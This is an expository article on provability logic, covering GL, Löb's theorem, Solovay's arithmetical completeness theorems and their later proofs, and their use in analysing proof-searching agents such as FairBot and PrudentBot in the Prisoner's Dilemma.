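# Solovay's completeness theorems and the logic of agents that act on proofs

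## Provability becomes a modal logic, 1931 to 1975

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Logicians write "the theory proves that" as an operator on sentences, □, and investigate which general laws it obeys. For Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the natural numbers, these laws are those of a small system called GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL includes all of them, and since 2013 researchers have used GL to work out what two computer programs do when each searches for proofs about the other before acting. Both developments rest on results from between 1931, when Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, and the mid-1970s.

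### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a first-order theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its standard axioms, as listed in *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov 2017), are the induction schema and the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of successor, addition and multiplication. By induction, if 0 has a property that the language can express, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. For example, x + 0 = x is a basic axiom, but proving that 0 + x = x for every x requires induction.

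PA has vocabulary only for numbers, not for sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave every expression a code number. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, Panu Raatikainen assigns 1 to the symbol "0" and 5 to "=", then codes a string of symbols as a product of powers of successive primes. The sentence 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, and factoring 2430 recovers the sentence. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it has a code too.

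An arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) expresses that x codes a proof of the formula with code y, which can be checked mechanically. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of Prf(x, y) gives the provability predicate, Prov(y). The notation □A abbreviates Prov applied to the code of A. The formula 0 = 0 has code 2430, so □(0 = 0) means that some number codes a proof of the formula with code 2430. Unlike Prf, Prov is not decidable, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends.

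Most of what follows uses only three facts about this predicate, called the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a more complicated version in 1939, and Löb later simplified it.

- D1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A. PA proves 0 = 0, so it also proves □(0 = 0).
- D2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof that 6 is even, and another that 36 is even if 6 is, one can join them and add "36 is even" as a last line.
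- D3: PA proves □A → □□A. If PA proves 0 = 1, for instance, then PA proves that it proves 0 = 1, and this whole conditional is a theorem of PA.

D1 is easy to prove, because a proof of A has a code and PA can verify that code by calculation. Proving D3 requires carrying out the same argument inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages of tedious work according to the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. D1 does not make A → □A a theorem, because that implication is false when A is true but unprovable.

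The last tool is the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝), where ⌜B⌝ is the numeral for B's code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* proves this by substitution. Let F(x) state that C holds of the code that results when the numeral for x replaces the variable in the formula with code x. Let k be the code of F(x), and let B be F(k). Then B states that C holds of the code of F(k), which is B's own code, and PA can carry out the calculation that shows this. Taking C(x) to be "PA does not prove x" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

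### Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

Gödel showed that PA does not prove G, provided PA is consistent. In the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952, Leon Henkin considered a sentence of the opposite kind, H, which expresses its own provability, so PA proves H ↔ □H. He asked whether PA proves H or whether H is independent of PA.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He allowed any formula P(x) such that PA proves P of a sentence's code exactly when PA proves the sentence. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, retell a simple example that Henkin suggested. Let t be a term that denotes the code of the sentence "t ≠ t, and PA proves t", and let the predicate be "x ≠ t, and PA proves x". Applying the predicate to t gives the sentence whose code t denotes, and PA refutes that sentence because t = t. The predicate still meets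 Kreisel's condition, because the only sentence it excludes is one that PA does not prove anyway. Henkin objected that such a formula expresses a different proposition from provability, even if the two have the same extension. Halbach and Visser also point out a more tangible defect, which is that the contrived predicate violates D2.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered the question for every predicate that meets conditions of this sort. H is provable, and it is provable because of a much more general fact, now called Löb's theorem:

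If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

PA proves H ↔ □H for Henkin's sentence H, so it proves □H → H and therefore, by Löb's theorem, H. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The referee suggested the general statement, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was that referee.

For the proof, suppose that PA proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then A". PA then proves each of these lines:

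1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □L → □(□L → A), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → □□L, by D3.
5. □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → A, from line 5 and the supposition □A → A.
7. L, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □L, from line 7 by D1.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

At the referee's suggestion, Löb also notes in his paper that the method yields a paradox in ordinary language. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If the sentence is true, then A follows. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A is. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because, although A always follows from "A is true", it follows from □A inside PA only where PA proves □A → A. Every theorem of PA is true of the numbers, so every sentence □A → A is true. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves such a sentence only in the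 trivial case where it already proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let ⊥ be a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1. We can write the consistency of PA as ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem, with ⊥ in place of A, PA would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

Adding PA's consistency statement, ¬□⊥, to PA as an axiom gives the theory PA+1. Löb's argument applies to PA+1 as much as to PA, so PA+1 does not prove its own consistency either. PA+2 adds that statement as a further axiom, and so on. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is ¬□□⊥. Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) record the general result in *The Logic of Provability*: consistency iterated n times is equivalent to ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes. PA+n is therefore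 equivalent to PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥.

### The axioms of GL

The derivations so far manipulate boxes and hardly involve numbers, which suggests studying the boxes by themselves. Gödel had pointed out in 1933 that one can treat provability as a modal operator, like "necessarily". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the characteristic axiom of GL first appeared in print in 1963, in a paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

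Modal formulas are built from letters p, q, ..., the constant ⊥, the usual connectives and □. A realization translates them into arithmetic by assigning an arithmetical sentence to each letter, keeping the connectives, and interpreting □ as provability in PA. Each axiom and rule of GL then corresponds to a fact about provability in PA.

| Part of GL | Matching fact about PA |
|---|---|
| All propositional tautologies; modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) | PA contains propositional logic |
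| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | D2 |
| □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom | PA proves Löb's theorem about itself |
| Necessitation: from A, infer □A | D1 |

Löb's theorem is a statement about PA, but Löb's axiom has to be a theorem in PA, so it needs its own proof. Let M be the sentence □(□A → A) → □A. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that PA proves □M → M. Working in PA, assume □M and □(□A → A). D3 gives □□(□A → A). With □M and D2, this yields □□A. Applying D2 to □(□A → A) then gives □A. So PA proves □M → M, and hence M.

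D3 has no row because GL derives it. Dick de Jongh found the derivation, which applies Löb's axiom to the formula A ∧ □A. Given □A, GL proves □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). The axiom then gives □(A ∧ □A), and □□A follows.

Every axiom of GL is a theorem of PA under any realization, and the rules preserve this, so whatever GL proves is provable in PA under every realization. This is arithmetical soundness, and its converse is Solovay's theorem. Soundness makes some proofs very short. For example, putting ⊥ for A in Löb's axiom gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥, so PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

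GL does not include the formula □A → A, which many other modal logics do. Gödel gave the reason in 1933. A theory that proved the formula for every A would prove □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the theory's own consistency. Adding the formula to GL makes the system inconsistent. The new axiom gives □⊥ → ⊥, necessitation gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom gives □⊥, from which ⊥ follows.

### Kripke models and height

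One can show that GL does not prove a formula by finding a Kripke model in which GL's theorems hold and the formula fails. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds "see" which, and a choice of which letters are true at each world. Connectives work as usual at each world, and □A holds at a world when A holds at every world it sees. If a world sees no worlds, every □A holds there, including □⊥.

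The models for GL are finite, transitive (if u sees v and v sees w, then u sees w) and irreflexive (no world sees itself). A chain of worlds in such a model can never return to where it began, so it must stop. The height of a world is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts from it. Worlds that see nothing have height 0, and every world sees only worlds of smaller height.

Löb's axiom holds in all these models. Suppose it fails at a world w. Then □(□A → A) holds at w but □A does not, so w sees at least one world where A is false. Let v be such a world of least height. Every world that v sees is lower than v, and w sees it too, by transitivity, so A is true there because v has least height among the worlds w sees where A is false. Hence □A holds at v. Since w sees v, □A → A also holds at v, so A is true at v, a contradiction.

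Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that the theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every finite, transitive, irreflexive model. He did not know that GL had anything to do with arithmetic. De Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently.

The harder half of Segerberg's theorem is building a countermodel for any formula that GL does not prove. Japaridze and de Jongh's version takes the finite set of the formula's subformulas and their negations, and uses its maximal consistent subsets as worlds. A world w sees w′ when w′ contains both D and □D for every □D in w, and also contains some boxed formula that w lacks. The last condition prevents any world from seeing itself. If □C is missing from w, then w must see a world where C fails. The construction uses one that contains □C, ¬C, and both D and □D for every □D in w. If these formulas were inconsistent, the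 boxed formulas in w would prove □(□C → C), and by Löb's axiom □C would be in w, contrary to assumption. Perini Brogi and Maggesi (2021), in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, checked a proof of Segerberg's theorem by computer in HOL Light, after deriving about 120 lemmas within GL.

Because the countermodels are finite, a computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula. The memory it needs grows only polynomially with the formula's length, though the problem is as hard as any that can be solved within such a memory limit. No algorithm can decide whether PA proves an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic.

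Letterless formulas, which contain only ⊥, connectives and boxes, are even easier, because their truth at a world depends only on its height. The formula □⊥ holds only at height 0, □□⊥ at heights 0 and 1, and □ⁿ⊥ at all heights below n. The axiom that takes PA to PA+n is therefore true at height n and above.

### Fixed points

The diagonal lemma guarantees that self-referential sentences exist but reveals little about what they mean. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently answered that question completely for sentences that refer to themselves only through provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia dates the result to 1975; Halbach and Visser date de Jongh's unpublished proof to 1974 and Sambin's paper to 1976.

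A letter p is modalized in a formula A(p) if each of its occurrences lies inside a box. The fixed point theorem states that if p is modalized in A(p), there is a formula B, containing only letters of A(p) other than p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). If GL also proves C ↔ A(C), then it proves B ↔ C, so the solution is unique up to provable equivalence. If p is not modalized, a solution may not exist, as with p ↔ ¬p, or may not be unique, as with p ↔ p, which every formula solves.

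In Gödel's case, the equivalence is p ↔ ¬□p. In a model where it holds at every world, p is false at height 0 and true everywhere else. A world of height 0 has no accessible worlds, so □p is true there and p is false. Every higher world has access to some world of height 0, where p is false, so □p is false at the higher world and p is true. The formula ¬□⊥ is true at exactly the same worlds as p, so by Segerberg's theorem GL proves that the two are equivalent whenever p ↔ ¬□p holds and is provable. G meets that condition in PA, by the diagonal lemma and D1. PA therefore proves G ↔ ¬□⊥, which means that the Gödel sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

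The same calculation handles other sentences.

| Equation | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and above | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p (Gödel) | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p (Henkin) | true | true | true | ¬⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |

It also suggests why solutions are unique. When p is modalized, its value at a world depends only on lower worlds, so the values at height 0 determine those at height 1, and so on. Japaridze and de Jongh see the theorem as partly negative, because it means that diagonalizing purely modal formulas will not produce essentially new arithmetical sentences.

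*A primer on provability logic*, a post for researchers who study proof-searching programs, gives the theorem for several equations at once. One example is the pair p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. At height 0 both boxes are true, so p is true and q is false. At height 1, p is false because q fails below, and q is false because p holds below. From height 2 upwards, p is false and q is true. The solutions are □⊥ for p and ¬□□⊥ for q. The primer points out that uniqueness extends to arithmetic. For any arithmetical sentences P and Q, if PA proves P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ ¬□P, then PA proves that P is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA and Q to the consistency of PA+1.

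## Solovay's two theorems and their proof, 1976 to 2026

Arithmetical soundness means that every theorem of GL is a general law of provability that PA can prove. Solovay (1976), in *Provability interpretations of modal logic*, proved the converse, that every such law is a theorem of GL. He also found the system whose theorems are the laws that are true of PA, whether or not PA can prove them.

### The two theorems

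For a realization *, let p* be the arithmetical sentence it assigns to the letter p, and let A* be its translation of a formula A. So (□A)* means that PA proves A*. A formula with letters has infinitely many translations, some of which may be provable in PA while others are not. For example, □p → p becomes a theorem of PA if p* is 0 = 0. If p* is 0 = 1, it amounts to PA's consistency statement, which is true but unprovable in PA.

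Solovay's first theorem is:

GL proves A if and only if PA proves A* for every realization *.

The second theorem concerns truth rather than provability and needs a stronger system, S. The axioms of S are all theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens.

S proves A if and only if A* is true for every realization *.

S has no necessitation rule, because applying that rule to □⊥ → ⊥ would lead to a contradiction. So S proves ¬□⊥ but not □¬□⊥, which matches the fact that PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency.

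Only finitely many of S's extra axioms matter for any one formula. By the completeness theorem for S in Japaridze and de Jongh, S proves A exactly when GL can derive A from the formulas □B → B, where □B ranges over the boxed subformulas of A.

Soundness is the easy half of each theorem. The axioms □A → A are true under every realization because PA's theorems are true, and modus ponens preserves truth. To prove completeness, the hard half, one has to take any formula that GL does not prove and find arithmetical sentences for its letters such that PA does not prove the result.

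### From a countermodel to arithmetic

Suppose that GL does not prove A. By Segerberg's theorem, A fails at some world of a finite, transitive, irreflexive model. Keep only that world and the worlds it sees, and number them 1 to n, so that A fails at world 1 and world 1 sees all the others. Then add a world 0 that sees worlds 1 to n.

Solovay's idea was to define a function h from numbers to worlds and to represent each world w by the sentence Lim(w), "h eventually reaches w and stays there". In Japaridze and de Jongh's presentation, h starts at world 0, so h(0) = 0, and continues as follows:

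- If x codes a PA-proof of ¬Lim(w), for some world w that h(x) sees, then h(x + 1) = w.
- Otherwise h(x + 1) = h(x).

The function h moves to a visible world when it reaches a proof that it will not stay there. Its definition uses the sentences Lim(w), which themselves mention h. This self-reference is legitimate in arithmetic for the same reason as in Gödel's sentence. Solovay used the recursion theorem, which lets a computable function refer to its own definition. The function is easy to compute, since one can check mechanically what, if anything, x proves. Every move leads to a world of smaller height, so h moves only finitely often and therefore has a limit.

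In fact h never moves at all. If its limit were a world w other than 0, it would have moved there because PA proves ¬Lim(w). That sentence would be false, but PA proves no false sentences. PA cannot reproduce this argument, which relies on the truth of PA's own theorems. It does prove three facts about h:

1. The function has exactly one limit among the worlds 0 to n.
2. If w sees u, then Lim(w) → ¬□¬Lim(u). Suppose h settles at w and PA proves ¬Lim(u). Every theorem has arbitrarily long proofs, because one can always add redundant lines. One of these proofs has a code larger than the stage at which h settled, and h would move to u when it reached that code.
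3. If w is not 0, then Lim(w) → □(the limit of h is a world that w sees). Since h reaches w, PA can verify by calculation that it does. From w it can only stay or move to worlds that w sees, and it came to w because PA proves that it does not stay.

Each sentence Lim(w) is also consistent with PA. World 0 is the actual limit and sees every other world, so by the second fact PA does not refute Lim(w) for any w from 1 to n. Lim(0) is consistent with PA because it is true.

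Let p* be the disjunction of the sentences Lim(w) for those worlds w from 1 to n where p is true, or ⊥ if there are none. Then for every formula B and every world w from 1 to n, PA proves Lim(w) → B* if B holds at w, and Lim(w) → ¬B* if B fails there. For letters, this follows from the definition of p* and the first fact. The connectives are straightforward, but formulas of the form □C take more work.

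If □C holds at w, then C holds at every world u that w sees, and PA proves Lim(u) → C* for each such u. Given Lim(w), PA also proves that the limit is one of these worlds, by the third fact, so PA proves C*. If □C fails at w, then w sees a world u where C fails, and PA proves Lim(u) → ¬C*. A proof of C* would therefore yield a proof of ¬Lim(u), but given Lim(w), there is no such proof, by the second fact.

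Since A fails at world 1, PA proves Lim(1) → ¬A*. If PA also proved A*, it would refute Lim(1), which is consistent with PA. So PA does not prove A*, and the first theorem follows.

World 0 is necessary because the third fact fails for the place where h starts, since h did not get there through a proof of ¬Lim(0). For the second theorem, world 0 has to be part of the countermodel, because Lim(0) is the true one among the sentences Lim(w). If S does not prove A, there is a model in which A fails at the root and □B → B holds there for every subformula □B of A. This root serves as world 0, and the disjunctions p* may now include Lim(0). If such a □B holds at the root, B holds there too, and so at every world. Every sentence Lim(w) then implies B*, so PA proves B*. PA therefore proves Lim(0) → ¬A*, and since Lim(0) is true, A* is false.

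### A worked example

The formula □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) means that if PA proves a disjunction, it proves one of the disjuncts. It fails in a model where only worlds 2 and 3 are accessible from world 1, no world is accessible from 2 or 3, p is true only at 2, and q is true only at 3. At world 1, □(p ∨ q) is true, but □p is false because p is false at world 3, and □q is false because q is false at world 2.

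The construction adds world 0, then sets p* to Lim(2) and q* to Lim(3). The table lists what would follow from each possible limit of h.

| Limit of h | PA proves p* ∨ q* | PA proves p* | PA proves q* | The realized formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | true |
| 1 | yes | no | no | false |
| 2 or 3 | yes | yes | yes | true |

Suppose the limit is 1. Then PA proves that h moved to 1 and does not stay there, so PA proves Lim(2) ∨ Lim(3). If PA proved Lim(2), it would refute Lim(3), and h would move from 1 to 3. If it proved Lim(3), h would move to 2. Either move would contradict the limit being 1, so PA proves neither. In the last row, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, because h has reached a world with no accessible worlds. The actual limit is 0, which makes the realized formula true, but PA does not prove it because Lim(1) is consistent with PA.

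This formula also has a much simpler unprovable realization. Let p* be the consistency statement ¬□⊥ and q* its negation. PA proves their disjunction but neither disjunct, so the realization is false, and S does not prove the formula either.

Simple sentences of this kind are not always enough. The same model refutes the formula □(□p → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p), since the first implication fails at world 2 and the second at world 3. Both worlds have height 0, so no letterless formula can be true at one and false at the other. In *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations*, Icard and Joosten (2012) showed that restricting realizations to letterless sentences gives the logic GL.3, which is GL with this formula added as an axiom scheme. They also point out that, by the fixed point theorem, diagonalizing modal formulas produces only letterless sentences, so this method cannot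 prove Solovay's theorem.

Solovay's sentences also depend on the order in which proofs occur. In PA, natural numbers code proofs, so the proofs are already ordered. *Infinitary provability logic* (2026) adapts the construction to a setting where any set can code a proof. The argument there needs an extra assumption that gives the theory a suitable well-ordering of its proofs.

### Letterless formulas

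A letterless formula has only one realization, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that realization. If GL does not prove a formula with letters, it follows only that at least one of its realizations is unprovable in PA.

The letterless case of the first theorem does not require the function h. If GL does not prove a letterless formula A, then A fails at some height n. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds only at height n, so GL proves that it implies ¬A. If PA proved A, it would also prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □ⁿ⊥, which is false.

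A letterless formula A whose boxes are nested d deep is true of the natural numbers exactly when it holds at all heights from d upwards. Its truth value is the same at all these heights, because each box adds at most one height at which the value can still change. If A holds at these heights, GL proves ¬□ᵈ⊥ → A, and PA therefore proves it too. Since ¬□ᵈ⊥ is true, so is A. If A fails at these heights, the same argument shows that ¬A is true.

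| Formula | Heights where it fails | Provable in PA | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | none | yes | yes |
| ¬□⊥ | 0 | no | yes |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | 1 | no | yes |
| □□⊥ | 2 and above | no | no |

Calculating the values at heights 0 to d settles both questions in time polynomial in the length of the formula. The next section uses this calculation to find out what modal agents do.

### Decidability and limits

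By the first theorem, the decision procedure for GL also determines which modal formulas PA proves under every realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem PSPACE-complete, a term for the memory requirements described earlier. Membership in S is also decidable, because it reduces to a question about GL.

If GL does not prove a formula with letters, completeness implies that PA fails to prove some realization of it, but does not determine whether PA proves a given realization. For example, GL does not prove p → □p, but PA proves its realization when p* is 0 = 0 and, by D3, when p* is any sentence of the form □B. PA does not prove the realization when p* is ¬□⊥.

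Several logicians, including Sergei Artemov, Franco Montagna and Albert Visser, strengthened the first theorem around 1980. They proved uniform arithmetical completeness, which means that a single realization works for all formulas. This realization replaces the letters with a fixed sequence of arithmetical sentences, and for every formula A, PA proves A* exactly when GL proves A. PA therefore proves about these sentences only what it proves about all sentences.

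Other choices of sentences satisfy additional laws, and Volodya Shavrukov later characterized which sets of laws can occur. Japaridze and de Jongh state his result for sets of modal formulas that contain GL's theorems, that are closed under modus ponens and necessitation, and that a program can list. Some realization makes exactly the formulas in such a set provable in PA if and only if the set is consistent, contains A whenever it contains □A, and contains □A or □B whenever it contains □A ∨ □B.

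Solovay's theorems do not extend to formulas with quantifiers, such as ∀x □P(x). *On the degrees of unsolvability of modal predicate logics of provability* (McGee 1994) collects several results on how complex the quantified case is. Valery Vardanyan proved that no algorithm can list the quantified modal formulas that PA proves under every interpretation, so no computable set of axioms generates them all. George Boolos and McGee showed that no algorithm could decide which quantified modal formulas are true under every interpretation, even if it had access to the correct answer to every question of arithmetic.

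### Other theories and other provability predicates

The first theorem holds for many theories besides PA. A theory is Σ₁-sound if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with property P", where P is mechanically checkable. Every sentence □A has this form. Japaridze and de Jongh report that GL is the provability logic of every Σ₁-sound theory, as long as the theory is strong enough and a program can list its axioms. They consider this stability a drawback in one respect, because theories that differ greatly in strength have the same provability logic.

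A consistent theory that is not Σ₁-sound may prove □ⁿ⊥ about itself for some n. For instance, PA with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Visser showed in 1981 that the logic of such a theory is GL plus □ⁿ⊥ for the smallest such n. If the theory doesn't prove □ⁿ⊥ for any n, its logic is still GL.

Solovay's theorems are harder to extend to very weak theories. Dick de Jongh, Marc Jumelet and Montagna proved in 1991 that the theorems hold for IΔ₀+EXP, a fragment of PA with very restricted induction and an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. Theories of bounded arithmetic do not prove that 2ˣ always exists. GL is sound for some of them, but in 2012 Icard and Joosten described their full provability logic as still an open question. The obstacle is the third fact about h, which requires the theory to prove that it can verify its own calculations. Under a plausible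 assumption in complexity theory, bounded arithmetic cannot prove this as generally as Solovay's proof needs.

The logic also depends on the choice of provability predicate. *Arithmetical completeness for some extensions of the pure logic of necessitation* (2024) reports that Taishi Kurahashi constructed a predicate whose logic is N, in which necessitation is valid but the distribution axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B) is not. N contains exactly the laws that hold for every provability predicate satisfying D1.

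### Later proofs

In 2009 Joseph Shipman asked on a mailing list for important theorems that have essentially only one proof, and Giovanni Sambin suggested Solovay's. The 1991 proof by de Jongh, Jumelet and Montagna had already done without the function h by obtaining the sentences for the worlds directly from the diagonal lemma, but Icard and Joosten consider these sentences essentially the same as Solovay's.

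In 2017, Pakhomov found a proof that defines its sentences explicitly, without fixed points. His example is the worked example above in contrapositive form. Let log*(x) be the greatest number of times one can apply the function 2ⁿ, starting from 0, without exceeding x. The successive values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so log*(x) is 4 for every x from 16 to 65,535. Let V be the sentence "PA proves 0 = 1, and log* of the smallest such proof is even", and let U be the same sentence with "odd" in place of "even". V and U exclude each other, so PA proves ¬V ∨ ¬U, but it proves neither ¬V nor ¬U. Taking V as p* and U as q* therefore refutes the formula.

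Pakhomov shows that V and U are both consistent with PA by using non-standard models, which satisfy PA's axioms but contain elements larger than every ordinary number. A theorem about these models lets him control roughly where the first "proof" of a contradiction appears, and so whether its log* is even or odd. The argument still depends indirectly on fixed points, because it relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and on other results that use the diagonal lemma. It is unclear whether the method works for theories weaker than PA.

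*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (November 2026) keeps Solovay's basic method but embeds a failed proof search in arithmetic instead of a Kripke model. The search is systematic, and it fails if GL does not prove the formula. The approach is useful for logics that lack convenient models, such as ER, which has two provability operators.

Saitou and Noguchi completed a proof of Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4 on 6 April 2025, without any AI-generated code, and described it in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (September 2026). Earlier computer-checked work on GL, such as Perini Brogi and Maggesi's, had covered its modal side. Saitou and Noguchi know of no previous mechanization of the arithmetical side.

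Saitou and Noguchi reason about an arbitrary model of IΣ₁, a fragment of PA, and then use the fact that whatever holds in every model of a theory is provable in it. This spares them from writing out derivations in a formal theory defined inside Lean, which would have been extremely laborious. They prove Visser's general version of the first theorem for theories that extend IΣ₁ and derive the result for PA from it. Their library also includes the second theorem and the result that letterless realizations yield GL.3, but not yet uniform completeness.

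## Modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2013 and 2014

In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, held a workshop at which researchers applied provability logic to games between proof-searching programs. In GL, each game reduces to a letterless formula, so calculating truth values at successive heights gives the outcome.

### Programs that read each other's code

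In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so in a single round both have reason to defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

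The situation changes if the players submit programs, each of which receives the other's source code and then outputs C or D. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014). If one player submits CliqueBot, the other's best response is to submit it too, because CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered the result in 2004 and introduced the name "program equilibrium".

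CliqueBot defects if even a comment in its opponent's code differs from its own. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee used a formula of recursion theory, so their programs would have defected against each other. A list of acceptable opponents helps only if the programmers anticipate each other's work. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, neither simulation ever finishes.

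### FairBot and PrudentBot

Vladimir Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010) replaced simulation with proof search. It described two programs, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof, shorter than some huge limit, that both return the same value, and it offered a tentative proof that they would cooperate. His draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012) argues that the result holds for programs that differ in coding style, comments and other irrelevant details. Slepnev reported in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”* that academic researchers already knew about cooperation between exact copies but, as far as he knew, not about cooperation through Löb's theorem.

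The agent now called FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with its opponent" and q be "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". Then FairBot's definition is p ↔ □q. Slepnev's condition from 2010 corresponds to p ↔ □(p ↔ q), which defines the same agent, as *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) points out. Substituting □q for p in Slepnev's condition gives □q ↔ □(□q ↔ q), which GL proves with Löb's axiom. So □q is a fixed point of the condition, and because fixed points are unique, it is the only one.

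Because provability in PA is undecidable, LaVictoire and colleagues treat FairBot and their other agents as arithmetical formulas, or as programs that can consult an oracle about provability, rather than as ordinary programs. They regard this as a simplification and expect versions with suitably bounded proof searches to behave the same way.

Now take two FairBots written by different people in different languages. Let p be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and q be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". By definition, PA proves p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. It then proves each of these lines:

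1. □(p ∧ q) → (□p ∧ □q), by D1 and D2.
2. (□p ∧ □q) → (p ∧ q), from the two definitions.
3. □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), from lines 1 and 2.
4. p ∧ q, by Löb's theorem.

So both FairBots cooperate. No parallel argument leads to mutual defection. A FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable, since this would amount to proving its own consistency.

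The two FairBots need not use the same theory. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom □⊥, because both theories prove everything that PA proves. However, the false axiom makes the second FairBot exploitable. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent will in fact defect, but PA plus □⊥ proves that it cooperates, so a FairBot using that theory cooperates and gets 0. FairBot is unexploitable (it never cooperates with an opponent that defects) only if its theory proves no false sentence about what opponents do.

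FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), LaVictoire and colleagues argue against considering this a virtue, using a deliberately silly example about a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but it would do so whatever the person did, and nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay it. The paper adds that if one does care about the other party's welfare, the payoffs change and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

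PrudentBot avoids this weakness. It cooperates if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the agent that always defects.

PA+1 proves a sentence A exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → A, so PrudentBot's definition is p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬r), where r stands for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". LaVictoire had earlier devised an agent called Masquerade that met most of the same aims but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes the outcomes of matches.

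Proof-based agents can also cooperate with agents that simulate their opponents. One such simulating agent avoids an endless regress of simulations by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copying its opponent's simulated move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2022) shows that this agent cooperates with FairBot and, after a minor modification, with PrudentBot.

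### Modal agents and rank

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A formula determines a modal agent's move from what the opponent does against that agent and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. The formula must be fully modalized, meaning that its letters occur only inside boxes. PA must also prove, for every opponent, that the agent cooperates exactly when the formula holds.

An agent's rank is the number of layers of simpler agents in its definition. An agent of rank 0 refers only to its opponent's move against it, and an agent of rank k may refer to agents of any lower rank.

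| Agent | Formula for cooperating | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ¬⊥ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □q | 0 |
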